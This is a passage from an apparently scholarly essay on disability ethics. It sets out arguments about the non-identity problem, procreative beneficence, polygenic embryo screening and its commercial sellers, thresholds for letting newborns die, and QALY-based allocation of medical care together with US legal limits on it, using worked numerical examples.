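Parfit imagined two medical programmes competing for the same money. One would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the foetus, and treat those who have it. The other would test women planning a pregnancy for a condition that disables any child conceived while it lasts, and advise those who have it to wait two months until it passes. Under either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without a disability instead of 1,000 with one. Cancelling the programme for pregnant women would leave 1,000 particular children worse off than they could have been. Cancelling the other would make no child worse off, since the disabled children would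 not have existed if their mothers had waited. Parfit nevertheless thought the two programmes equally worthwhile.

He supported that judgement with a principle for comparing two outcomes in which the same number of people exist. If the people in one outcome would have a lower quality of life than the different people in the other, the first outcome is worse. An outcome containing a child with a well-being of 0.9 is therefore better than one containing a different child at 0.7, although no one gains the 0.2. The principle does not imply that the child at 0.7 has been wronged, and it does not cover the choice between having a child and having none. It counts a disability as making an outcome worse only if the disability lowers well-being, which the mere-difference view denies.

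Other philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody. David Boonin accepts the consequence that a woman who conceives now instead of waiting does nothing wrong, provided her child's life is worth living. On this view, Parfit's programme for women planning a pregnancy would benefit only parents and whoever pays for care, not any child.

Seana Shiffrin argues that an act can harm someone without leaving him worse off overall. In her example, a rich man drops gold bars from a plane onto an island, and one breaks the arm of an islander, who gets to keep the bar. The islander may be richer, but he can still have a complaint about his arm. But if the argument applies to birth, every child has a complaint, because every life includes pain. Applying it to disability also assumes that a disability is a harm in the way a broken arm is.

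Caspar Hare suggests that parents should care about "their child", whoever that turns out to be. Similarly, a safety official who makes next year's car accidents less severe does her job well, even if her rules also change who has the accidents. This explains why a mother might have a reason to wait to conceive, although that reason may not concern any particular person.

The choice between these views can change whether the parents should wait. Suppose waiting would lead to a child with a well-being of 0.9 instead of one with 0.7, but would lower the parents' well-being by 0.05. If the gap of 0.2 counts in full, they should wait. If a gain that benefits nobody counts for only a fifth as much as a gain to a particular person, the gap is worth 0.04, which is less than the parents' loss, and they should conceive now.

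### Procreative beneficence

In 2001 Julian Savulescu proposed the principle of procreative beneficence. According to Polyakov, Amor and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection*, it tells parents to pick, from all the children they could have, one whose life they can expect to go at least as well as any other's. One can write it as an expected-value rule. For each embryo e, calculate

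Σ P(L given e and the available information) × W(L)

where L is a possible life and W(L) is its well-being, and choose the embryo with the highest total.

Savulescu's example is a couple with two embryos, one of which has a predisposition to asthma. Suppose the predisposition raises the probability of asthma from 10% to 40%, and asthma lowers well-being by 0.02. The expected difference in well-being is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. The two children would differ in thousands of other ways, many far more important, but the couple knows nothing about those, so they affect both expected totals equally. The principle therefore favours the embryo without the predisposition, even though the resulting child could easily have the worse life.

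In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, Savulescu and Kahane (2009) restate the principle as a "significant moral reason" to select the child expected to have the most well-being. They add that the principle does not favor normal bodies, because on their welfarist account only the child's expected well-being matters.

In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, Sparrow (2007) objects that Savulescu moves from the claim that parents have some reason to want the best for their children to the stronger claim that they must try to produce the best child possible. The 2009 wording largely meets this objection, because a reason can be outweighed, for example by the strain of another IVF cycle. But if other reasons can outweigh the principle, it can't guide a couple's choice until they have decided how much those reasons count.

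Another objection is that people do not agree on which life is best. A defender can reply that the principle requires only that some lives can be compared, and that few people doubt that a life with severe chronic pain is worse than the same life without it. If two lives cannot be ranked, like those of the signing teacher and the hearing nurse described earlier, the principle permits choosing either.

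Prejudice is a further problem for the principle. If a society treats one group badly, a child from that group can expect a worse life, and the principle appears to recommend selecting against such children. Polyakov and colleagues report that men have a higher overall quality of life than women, but die younger and get more of most of the diseases that embryo tests cover. A couple following the principle might therefore choose a boy if they measured quality of life, or a girl if they measured disease. Savulescu and Kahane can answer that selection may harm other people, by reinforcing prejudice or unbalancing the population, and that this can outweigh the reason to choose the child with the best prospects. That answer seems right, but it relies on values that are not in the formula above.

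### Whether selection insults disabled people

The expressivist objection is that selecting against a disability sends a hurtful message to people who live with it. Adrienne Asch, one of its best-known defenders, argued that such selection lets a single trait stand for the whole person, because the parents treat the one fact they know about the possible child as a sufficient reason not to have him. Similarly, *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that embryo screening "stigmatizes disability".

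Critics reply that an act has a message only if the person means to send one or a convention gives it one. Parents who stop at three children, for example, are not insulting fourth children. A couple who select against Down syndrome may be thinking of their own age, their money or the children they already have. Critics add that nobody takes offence when a pregnant woman accepts treatment that would prevent a disability.

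The non-identity problem weakens the comparison with treatment, because treatment changes a child's body, whereas selection means that a different child will exist. A woman with an inherited condition could welcome a cure for her children and still take it personally when a relative selects against the condition, as some people with hypohidrotic ectodermal dysplasia do. Their reaction does not prove that the relative meant to insult them, but their distress is a harm that should count in any calculation of everybody's well-being.

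The objection is more persuasive against institutions. A health service or company has to choose which conditions to test for, and it publishes the list. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), an ethics opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, warns that such test panels can create a hierarchy of diseases and stigmatise affected families. It also suggests that research funding and clinical experience may decline if fewer people are born with a condition. A national programme might have this effect, though one couple's choice has almost none. A government could offset it by paying for research and support, and whether it does so is better evidence of its attitude than the existence of the test.

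### Three meanings of zero

Choosing between two embryos does not require a zero point, since moving the zero leaves their ranking unchanged. A zero point becomes necessary when one option is to have no child, and three different baselines are then easy to confuse:

- Being dead is the zero of the health-state scale. It is the alternative for someone who already exists and would lose the rest of her life.
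- Never existing is the alternative to being conceived. Nobody is in that condition, so some philosophers give it a value of 0 and others deny that it has any value for anyone.
- A life barely worth living is one whose benefits, over its whole length, only just outweigh its burdens.

A health-state utility of 0.3 means that the people surveyed would rather go on living in that state than die at once. They answered as people who already had friends, plans and a fear of death. A child has none of these before conception, so a couple cannot infer from those answers whether to start a life that would be spent in that state.

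The baselines also differ in how much of the life they cover. Suppose a child would have three years of severe pain, at a well-being of −2 a year, followed by ten years at 0.4. The whole life adds up to −6 + 4 = −2, so its burdens outweigh its benefits. But on his third birthday he has a total of 4 ahead of him, so his life is worth continuing. Suppose another child would have ten years at 0.8 and then three at −1. That life adds up to 5 and may be worth starting, but at age ten it is no longer worth continuing, if these numbers are all that matter.

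Fertility doctors must decide whether to help start a life when patients ask them to transfer an embryo with a serious genetic condition. ASRM's *Transfer of embryos affected by monogenic conditions* (2025) concludes that in most cases a doctor may ethically either help or refuse, but it makes an exception when the child is highly likely to have a life-threatening condition that causes severe disability early on. This exception resembles a threshold for lives worth starting, though the opinion describes it in medical terms and gives it no numerical value.

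### Newborns with an uncertain prognosis

For a baby in intensive care, the question is whether to continue a life. According to *Disability, discrimination and death* (Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2014), concern about future quality of life is behind a third to a half of decisions to limit life-saving treatment for newborns in Australia, northern Europe and the United States. The usual official rule lets doctors withdraw treatment only if the burdens of the child's future life would outweigh the benefits, which sets the threshold at zero net benefit.

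In *A Life Worth Giving?* (2011), Dominic Wilkinson, a philosopher and newborn specialist, defends the Threshold View, which holds that parents and doctors may let a baby die if his future well-being would be below a level slightly above zero. *Should Clinically Assisted Hydration and Nutrition Ever Be Withdrawn for a Neonate* explains that the view takes into account the burden of care and uncertainty about both the prognosis and morality. It allows doctors to withdraw life support from some babies who would probably have had lives worth living.

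Matthews, in *Book Review Death or Disability*, describes two mistakes. In a "let-die mistake", a baby who would have had a life worth living dies. In a "keep-alive mistake", doctors wait for a clearer prognosis and the child survives to a life that is not worth living. Wilkinson thinks the keep-alive mistake is more serious, and concludes that the threshold should be higher when the prognosis is uncertain.

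Suppose a baby has a 60% chance of a life whose well-being adds up to 10 and a 40% chance of one that adds up to −10. The expected total is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

so a plain expected-utility calculation favours treatment. If the bad outcome counts double, the total is 6 − 8 = −2 and the calculation favours letting the baby die. The prognosis is the same in both cases. Everything depends on whether the doubling is justified, and a let-die mistake takes away the only life that child will have.

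Waiting would reduce the uncertainty, because the effects of an early brain injury vary widely and often take years to show. But by then the child may be breathing without a ventilator, and the remaining way to let him die would be to withdraw food and fluids given by tube. Wilkinson would allow this in some cases, though many parents and doctors would find it much harder than turning off a ventilator. Some of his critics would keep the threshold near zero. They argue that doctors should weigh the reasons in each case directly rather than first using them to set a general threshold.

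Estimating where a baby falls on the scale is just as hard. Wilkinson and Savulescu discuss type 1 spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic condition that weakens a baby's muscles until he cannot breathe unaided and may be able to move only his eyes. In one study based on carers' reports, muscular dystrophy and spinal muscular atrophy together had a mean utility of 0.36, with the middle half of the values between 0.11 and 0.65. Yet in France, children kept alive on ventilators have communicated, been educated and formed relationships, and Wilkinson and Savulescu think it plausible that ventilation benefits such a child overall. *Worth living or worth dying?*, a survey of the British public about allowing disabled children to die, acknowledges that public opinion cannot directly settle how to weigh the benefits and burdens of a life.

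A threshold for starting lives could reasonably be higher than Wilkinson's. When a baby dies, he loses his future and his parents lose a child they know, whereas a couple who decide not to conceive take nothing away from anyone, unless possible people have a claim to exist. So a couple could consistently think it wrong to conceive a child with a certain condition and still want doctors to do everything possible for a baby who has it.

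### A 5% chance of a life not worth living

Many people believe it is wrong to create a child whose life would be miserable, but that there is no corresponding reason to create a child because he would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Jan Narveson, an early defender, wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. A common explanation is that a miserable child has a complaint about being created, but if a child who would have been happy is never conceived, no one exists to have a complaint.

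Suppose a couple has two embryos. Embryo A has a 95% chance of leading to a life of 50 years at a well-being of 0.8 per year, for a total of 40, and a 5% chance of leading to a life of ten years at −2 per year, for a total of −20. Embryo B is certain to lead to a life with a total well-being of 30. If never existing counts as 0, the results are as follows.

| Option | Good and bad lives count equally | Good lives count for nothing |
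|---|---|---|
| No child | 0 | 0 |
| Embryo A | 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 20 = 37 | −0.05 × 20 = −1 |
| Embryo B | 30 | 0 |

If good and bad lives count equally, A is best and there is a strong reason to have a child. Under the strict asymmetry, A is the worst option, and B is no better than having no child. A milder asymmetry, which gives the good life full weight but counts bad well-being more heavily, changes much less. Bad well-being would have to count eight times as much as good for B to be as good as A, and 38 times as much for having no child to be as good as A.

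The strict version implies that, as far as the child's interests go, everyone has a reason never to have children, because every pregnancy carries some risk of a life not worth living. Few people accept this. The parents' wishes could outweigh a small risk, but the parents would then be justifying a risk to the child by a benefit to themselves.

A more plausible version lets the chance of a good life cancel the chance of a bad one without creating a reason to have the child. In the example, the expected good of 38 cancels the expected harm of 1, so the couple may use embryo A or have no child. They may also have no child rather than use B. If they do want a child, they should prefer A to B under Parfit's same-number principle. These verdicts seem sensible, but no single set of utilities can represent them, because having no child would have to be exactly as good as both A and B, although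 A is better than B. Someone who holds this view must give up either the completeness axiom or the idea that an option's value does not depend on the alternatives.

### An index for ranking embryos

Companies now sell rankings of embryos that resemble the calculation Savulescu described. They use polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants on the risk of a disease. In 2022 a team made up mostly of founders and employees of Genomic Prediction, an American company that tests embryos, published an index that combines the scores for 20 diseases, including diabetes, heart disease, schizophrenia and several cancers. One can write it as

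index = Σ (average risk − predicted risk) × years of life lost

where the sum runs over the diseases, and the years lost are the average reduction in life expectancy for people with each disease. Suppose the average lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes is 35%, an embryo's predicted risk is 25% and the disease shortens life by six years. Diabetes then adds 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 years to that embryo's index.

The team tested the index on about 40,000 older people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large research database. They sorted unrelated people into random groups of ten, picked the person with the highest index in each group and compared the diseases in that person's medical records with the average. The estimated gain was about 4 DALYs, or 3 with groups of five.

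That result does not apply directly to embryos because a couple's embryos are siblings, whose scores have only about half the variance of scores in the general population. That alone would reduce the gain by a factor of about √2, from 4 DALYs to 2.8. The team also tested 21,539 pairs of siblings and found lower risks of many of the diseases in the sibling with the higher index, but nobody has followed children selected in this way into old age. The couple would have a child who can expect to lose 2.8 fewer years of healthy life than a different child would have lost, so no child gains those years.

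The weights also reflect value judgements. The index ranks embryos by years of life lost, so pain or disability that does not shorten life counts for nothing. Inflammatory bowel disease, which can cause decades of pain, has a very small weight. Major depression has about 1.6 times the weight of Alzheimer's disease, and parents who have nursed someone with dementia might reverse that order. The team used DALYs, which also count years lived with a disease, only to measure the gain afterwards.

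The choice of diseases matters as much as their weights, because leaving a condition out gives it a weight of zero. The team describes its choice as partly idiosyncratic, since it depended on which scores worked well. The index also assumes that a lost year matters equally at any age, and that each disease will shorten lives as much in 50 years as it does now. A family could reasonably dispute any of these assumptions, but they couldn't tell from a single number for each embryo which ones decided the ranking.

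Polyakov and colleagues observe that choosing a girl may reduce the overall risk of disease more than selecting by score does. A couple who pick the embryo with the lowest predicted risk may therefore be choosing a girl without realising it, unless the company adjusts for sex, as the team did in one version of its index.

### How accurate the predictions are

ASRM states that polygenic scores account for only 5–10% of the variation in disease. Heart disease has one of the better scores, but *Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection* (Grebe, Khushf and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than half of the people in the top tenth for genetic risk are never diagnosed with coronary artery disease, while 16% of those in the bottom tenth develop it. The scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry.

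How much embryo screening reduces disease risk depends heavily on how parents use the scores. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, modelled couples with five embryos, each of which would lead to a birth if implanted. Rejecting only embryos with scores in the riskiest 2% of the population reduced the risk of a disease by less than a tenth with today's scores. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score reduced it by more than a fifth in every scenario they modelled. But many couples have fewer than five usable embryos, and the benefit falls steeply below that number.

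These are relative reductions, and an expected-utility calculation needs absolute ones. In ASRM's example, selection can reduce the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%. Since 0.34% of Americans ever get the disease, the probability falls by 0.12 percentage points. If type 1 diabetes shortens healthy life by 15 years, the expected gain is 0.0012 × 15 = 0.018 years, or about a week.

Cut-offs can exaggerate the benefit in a similar way. Lencz and colleagues consider an average gain of 2.5 IQ points and a definition of cognitive impairment as an IQ below 70. About a third of people below 70 are within 2.5 points of it, so this gain would reduce "impairment" by about a third. But a child who moves from 69 to 71.5 has hardly changed, and his expected well-being may be the same.

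For a couple who could conceive without IVF, the calculation must also include the risks of the procedure, which Grebe and colleagues say include premature birth, low birth weight and an increased risk of birth defects. An expected gain of a week of healthy life would not justify much additional risk of these harms.

Polyakov, Savulescu and colleagues conclude that clinics should not yet offer these scores outside research. This is consistent with Savulescu's principle that parents should act on relevant information, because a score that carries little information gives parents only a weak reason to follow it.

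### What companies sell in 2026

ASRM currently holds that clinics should not offer polygenic screening to patients, and that selecting for traits such as height or intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Companies in the United States sell polygenic screening, including for these traits. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that Nucleus Genomics screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts height, body mass index, hair colour, eye colour and intelligence. Stein (2026), in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, reports that Herasight screens for health risks, height, longevity and IQ.

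In September 2026 Nucleus announced a model that it said could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores among ten embryos. Without the test, a couple would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the relevant gain is about 7 points, or about 5 with five embryos. The five-embryo figure is still twice the 2.5 points that researchers estimated in 2019.

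Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability between siblings. If scores and abilities follow bell curves, a score that accurate would identify the more able of two siblings about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately determine which embryo would be the smartest. The company said it would appeal. The company's figure and the watchdog's objection could both be right, since choosing by score can raise average ability and still often miss the embryo that would be the smartest.

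Neither IQ points nor disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) measure well-being. If one embryo has the best health index and another the highest predicted IQ, a couple choosing between them must decide how many IQ points are worth a year of healthy life. They also need evidence that a higher IQ would make their child's life go better, which a genetic test cannot provide.

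## Dividing medical care between people with and without disabilities

Patients already exist and have claims to care, unlike an embryo that a couple passes over, which never becomes a person with a claim to anything. When there is too little care for all patients, treating one means refusing another. Suppose Carol and Daniel both need the only available donor heart. Either would live for ten years with it and die within days without it. Carol has a long-standing disability, so her health-state utility after the transplant would be 0.6. Daniel has no other health problem, so his would be 1. Giving Carol the heart would gain 6 QALYs and giving it to Daniel would gain 10, so a hospital that maximises QALYs would give it to Daniel.

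### Double jeopardy

The figure of 0.6 is useful for choices within Carol's own life. If it comes from her own time trade-off, she should choose eight years without the disability over ten years with it.

The philosopher John Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, accepts using QALYs to choose between treatments for one patient but objects to using them to choose between patients. Someone may prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort for herself, but it does not follow that a stranger should get a healthy year while she dies. In Harris's example, six patients would each gain one year from treatment, and a seventh, George, would gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much. The same money buys seven years for George or one year for each of five others, so maximising QALYs favours George. All the patients might prefer seven years to one for themselves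 without agreeing that George should be the one to live.

Harris's best-known objection is that QALYs put disabled people in "double jeopardy". If a disaster leaves a woman with a poor quality of life and she then needs treatment to stay alive, that poor quality of life becomes the reason to refuse it. Harris thinks that choosing patients by quality of life is as unjust as choosing them by race or sex. In his view, a health service should save as many lives as it can and, if it cannot save everyone, choose between patients without unjust preference.

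The economist Alan Williams, a leading advocate of QALYs, replied in a piece printed with Harris's article. He held that an improvement in health has the same value whoever gets it, and that a health service should provide it unless doing so prevents a greater improvement for someone else. On this view, the hospital does not treat Carol as less important than Daniel, because it would also turn down a non-disabled patient who could gain only six years. *The double jeopardy objection to QALYs* (2014) similarly argues that we should be outraged at the unfairness of the world, not at a policy of helping the patients who would benefit most.

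This reply assumes that Carol would gain less than Daniel by staying alive. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* (Nielsen 2025) discusses the philosopher Frances Kamm's point that if 0.5 is all a person can have and the alternative is very bad, she may reasonably want it as much as she would want 1. A time trade-off compares Carol's life with a healthier one that the transplant cannot give her. It does not measure how her loss from dying would compare with Daniel's.

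One objection to Kamm's argument is that it may also give one more month of life the same weight as forty years, since a patient who can have only the month might want it as badly as another wants the forty years. Nielsen would treat length and quality of life differently. He compares two groups of ten people whose lives could be prolonged by treatment. One person in group A and five in group B have a disability. Those with a disability would gain 15 years at a utility of 0.8, and the others 20 years at a utility of 1. Group A would gain 192 QALYs and group B 160. Longer lives account for 20 of the 32 QALYs between them, and the lower utility accounts for 12. Nielsen thinks a health service can more easily justify counting the 20 than the 12. Carol and Daniel would live equally long, so on this view the hospital would have no reason to prefer him.

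### Not knowing which patient one will be

Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995) defended QALYs against Harris in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*. According to Pomona College's course notes, *QALYs and the original position*, they argued that QALYs often favour people in poor health, because treatment can improve a low quality of life more than a high one. They conceded that disabled people can lose out when lives are at stake, but argued that self-interested people behind a veil of ignorance would want the system to save lives where survival is most in the patient's interests.

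The course notes restate this as an expected-utility calculation. If we apply it to Carol and Daniel, the person choosing has an even chance of being either one.

- If Daniel gets the heart: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5
- If a coin toss decides: 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 4

Caution would not change the ranking, even for someone who followed Buchak's risk-weighted rule. The person choosing has a 50% chance of survival with either way of allocating the heart, and if Daniel always gets it, she can survive only in full health.

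Harris (1995) replied in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, so the person choosing has no reason to favour either patient. If he is right, the 6 and the 10 should be the same number, and the two rules have equal expected utility. The calculation cannot refute him, because it starts from the utilities he rejects. He also argued that people behind the veil might choose something unjust, such as slavery, and he questioned whether hypothetical consent can justify giving up the lives of people who never agreed to it. The point about consent is strong, because a woman born with Carol's disability never had an even chance of being Daniel, and under the QALY rule she would always lose to someone like him.

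Harris's alternative, giving everyone an equal chance of treatment, can save fewer lives. Edlin, McCabe and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Harris' understanding of CEA*, imagine five patients whose treatments cost £100, £100, £200, £500 and £1,000, and a budget of £1,200. Funding the cheapest treatments first saves four patients. Drawing names until the money runs out saves about 3.5 on average, but gives patients with cheaper treatments a better chance. To give all five the same chance, the service would have to stop after one name, and four people would die. Harris could fall back on saving as many lives as possible, but that also means funding the four cheapest treatments. The objection does not apply to Carol and Daniel, because a coin toss between them saves one life, as the QALY rule does.

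Harris also gives life-saving treatment priority over treatment that only improves quality of life. He cites a BBC programme's calculation that £200,000 would buy 10 QALYs from kidney dialysis or 266 from hip replacements. Someone behind the veil who wanted above all to avoid the worst outcome would choose dialysis, since dying is worse than living with an arthritic hip. But Edlin and colleagues point out that treatment can only postpone death. If postponing death always came first, one extra day of life for one patient would outrank any improvement in quality of life, no matter how large it was or how many people it helped.

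### Setting the disabled life at 1

The obvious way to protect Carol is to set her utility at 1, so that the transplant yields 10 QALYs whoever gets the heart. The case for this looks even stronger for conditions that the public rates as worse than being dead. *The QALY is ableist* points out that prolonging the life of a patient with such a condition counts as a loss of QALYs, even if she wants to live.

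Now suppose that Carol's heart is healthy and a new drug would cure her disability. With a utility of 0.6, ten years of the cure gain 4 QALYs. With a utility of 1, they gain nothing, and a health service that maximised QALYs would not pay for the drug at any price. It would also see no benefit in relieving her pain or helping her to move about. The low utility that costs Carol the heart is also what makes her cure worth buying. (Using patients' own ratings, which are usually higher than the public's, has a milder version of the same effect.)

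### Four changes to the formula

Economists have proposed several ways to give Carol a better claim to treatment without making her cure worthless. The table applies them to ten years of each patient's life. The severity and equity weights are illustrative.

| Method | Saving Daniel | Saving Carol | Curing Carol when she is not dying | Saving and curing Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
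| Equal value of life years gained | 8.5 | 8.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Health years in total | 10 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Severity weight of 1.5 for patients facing death | 15 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Equity weight of 1.67 for Carol | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 16.7 |

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American non-profit organisation that assesses the value of drugs, reports equal value of life years gained alongside QALYs. Campbell, Whittington and Pearson (2023), in *An Alternative Measure of Health for Value Assessment*, give a formula that one can write as

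gain = 0.851 × years added + years the patient would have lived anyway × improvement in utility

The 0.851 is the average utility of American adults. An earlier version by Erik Nord and colleagues valued each added year at 1.

This method does not count the quality of the added years, so saving Carol with her disability scores the same as saving her and curing it. The result can depend on which treatment is already in use. Campbell and colleagues compare 20 years at a utility of 0.9 with 22.4 years at 0.8. If the shorter life is the current standard, the longer one scores higher by 0.04. If the longer life is the standard, the shorter one scores higher by 0.08, because the formula reverts to ordinary QALYs when a treatment adds no years. They think such reversals are very unlikely in practice and recommend reporting both this measure and QALYs. In 32 comparisons that ICER published between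 2019 and 2021, gains were 16% larger on average under the new measure than in QALYs, and never smaller.

Health years in total counts each added year as 1 and also counts improvements in quality during those years. By this measure, saving and curing Carol produces 14 health years in ten calendar years, more than Daniel could gain in that time. *A principled approach to non‑discrimination in cost‑effectiveness* (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024) shows that both this measure and equal value of life years can rank treatments inconsistently when the standard treatment changes. *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences*, as its title suggests, does not treat every such inconsistency as a fault.

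Severity weights increase the value of a gain when the patient would otherwise be badly off. Postma, Noone and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the value of orphan drugs using conventional cost-effectiveness analysis*, compare a drug that raises patients' utility from 0.7 to 1 with one that raises it from 0.3 to 0.6. Both gains are 0.3, but they believe most people would think the sicker patients' gain more important. These weights would help Carol get a cure ahead of someone with a minor complaint, but they do not help her get the heart, because she and Daniel are equally close to death and receive the same weight.

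With a fixed budget, funding a treatment for some patients takes care away from others. If its QALYs are given a weight of 1.5, a treatment that gains 7 QALYs can displace one that gains 10. *Some Inconsistencies in NICE's Consideration of Social Values* criticises earlier NICE proposals for not applying the weights to the patients who lose care, who might be just as ill.

Equity weights adjust the value of a health gain according to who receives it. Turner and colleagues describe distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which examines how health gains and losses fall across groups and can account for inequality. Dividing 1 by Carol's utility of 0.6 gives her a weight of 1.67, which makes her claim to the heart equal to Daniel's and increases the value of curing her. But a QALY then no longer has the same value for everyone, and somebody must decide which groups get extra weight and how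 much. Saving and curing Carol would also outrank saving Daniel by 16.7 to 10, although either patient would then live ten years in full health.

The Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness framework, which Lakdawalla and Doctor favour, provides a reason for that weight. In its simplest form, it divides each gain by the patient's quality of life before the illness, which for Carol is 0.6. This adjustment would not help the accident victim in one of Harris's examples, who will survive with paraplegia if doctors treat him. His utility before the accident was 1, so ten years at 0.6 still count as 6. Lakdawalla and Doctor accept that their method avoids discrimination only under certain conditions.

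### Why every ranking has a cost

Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, argue that no change to the formula can remove every objection. Alice and Beth, both aged 20, have a disease that will soon kill them, and doctors can treat only one of them. There are three options:

- X: Alice lives for 45 years but is blind.
- Y: Beth lives for 60 years but is blind.
- Z: Beth lives for 35 years and keeps her sight.

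Y seems better than X because it gives a larger benefit of the same kind. Z seems better than Y because Beth, after careful thought, strongly prefers it, and Alice is no worse off. But choosing Z over X means giving up ten years of life because Beth would be able to see and Alice would not, which looks like disability discrimination. If we therefore rank X above Z, our rankings are circular.

Ranking the options by QALYs avoids the circle because it allows the discrimination. If blindness has a utility of 0.5, X, Y and Z are worth 22.5, 30 and 35 QALYs, so Z ranks highest. Under the equal value of life years measure, they are worth 38, 51 and 30, so Y ranks highest, although Beth does not want Y.

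A hospital could instead offer treatment to the patient who can gain the most years and let her choose which treatment to receive. Beth would then choose Z. But suppose that, as the doctor is about to inject her, the unused vial of Y falls and breaks. Alice can now gain the most years, so the doctor must treat Alice instead. Lotteries have a similar problem, because whether a treatment that nobody wants is available can change each patient's chances.

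Beckstead and Ord conclude that it is far from clear that health services should abandon QALYs. They show that every rule has a drawback, but not that the drawbacks are equally serious. Someone could reasonably think it worse for a public hospital to prefer sighted patients than for its rule to give odd results in a rare three-way choice.

### What NICE pays in England

Health agencies rarely choose between two named patients. Nielsen explains that analysts usually compare the average results of treatments for the same condition, and any treatment that passes is available to both disabled and non-disabled patients. Disability matters more when a drug treats a condition that leaves nearly all its patients disabled.

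Since April 2026 NICE has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. Suppose a drug costs £240,000 and gives each patient ten more years. If the patients are otherwise in full health, the drug costs £24,000 per QALY, which is below the range. If their condition leaves them with a utility of 0.6, it costs £40,000 per QALY, which is above the range. Under the equal value of life years measure, the cost would be about £28,200 per year gained for both groups.

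### American restrictions on QALYs

According to Beckstead and Ord, the objection became prominent in the United States after Oregon's attempt to use QALYs failed on anti-discrimination grounds. The former members of Congress Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Tony Coelho describe later restrictions in Roll Call's *Congress should ban metric that devalues people with disabilities*. In 2010 Congress barred Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, from using QALYs and similar measures in coverage and payment decisions. In 2019 the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, condemned QALYs in a report and pointed to disabled people in other countries who had lost access to care. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to extend Medicare's ban to other federal programmes. It did not become law, and its supporters have reintroduced it.

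The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but it bars officials from using evidence in a way that treats extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life as less valuable than extending someone else's.

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act also prohibits anyone who receives money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), including many hospitals and state programmes, from discriminating against disabled people. *Value assessment methods* (2024), a clause HHS added to the Code of Federal Regulations in May 2024, forbids recipients from denying disabled people an equal opportunity for care by using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". A hospital that gave Daniel the heart because Carol's years counted as 0.6 would appear to break this rule. The clause does not forbid using 0.6 to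 show that a cure would help her.

That clause, section 84.57 on value assessment, survived the changes of 2026. Texas and other states had sued to overturn the whole 2024 rule. On 31 August Texas, Alaska and Florida settled with the federal government. The three states and HHS's *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) asked the court to strike out the requirements to serve disabled people in the "most integrated setting", which favour care in the community over institutions. It did not ask the court to remove section 84.57. DREDF's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice's Proposed Resolution* (2026) condemns the settlement but confirms that it leaves the rest of the rule unchanged. *The Stack of Disability Awareness* (2026) reports that HHS amended the regulations again in November, to exclude gender dysphoria that does not result from a physical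 impairment. That amendment takes effect on 4 January 2027 and concerns who counts as disabled, not how to value treatments.

### What the two sides want

McMorris Rodgers and Coelho, who now chairs the Partnership to Improve Patient Care, want Congress to keep QALYs out of all federal health programmes. They argue that nobody else can judge the quality of life of a person with Down syndrome, and that the measure threatens access to transplants and to care for conditions such as spina bifida. The Partnership's *Equal Value of Life Years Gained (evLYG)* also criticises ICER's alternative because it does not count improvements in quality of life during added years, so a drug that both prolongs life and relieves a disability may be undervalued.

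Health economists reply that a health service with a fixed budget cannot avoid comparing benefits. If it pays more for the same amount of health in one patient, it has less to spend on others, which Edlin and colleagues argue is itself discriminatory. ICER's *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY* adds that without such comparisons drug companies can charge what they like, and insurers respond by restricting access. Disabled people often need more health care, so they have more to lose from high prices. Economists also value QALYs because they count the benefit of treatments that improve life without prolonging it, such as Carol's cure, which would have a value of zero if only years of life counted.

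The two sides disagree less about life-saving treatment than about cost-effectiveness analysis in general. ICER has drafted model legislation that would forbid states from assigning a lower value to extending life because of a disability, much as section 84.57 does. The legislation would also stop states from using cost per QALY to single out disabled patients as poor value for a treatment. States could still use QALYs to judge how much a drug improves patients' lives and what price that improvement justifies. If QALYs were banned completely, officials would need another way to compare Carol's cure with everything else the same money could buy.

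## Deciding when the moral values themselves are in doubt

Suppose a health service can afford only one of two programmes. Programme P would prevent a condition in 100 people for 50 years each. Programme Q would save the lives of three people, who would each live another 50 years in full health. The official in charge knows what people with the condition report about their lives, but she is unsure whether the condition makes a life go worse.

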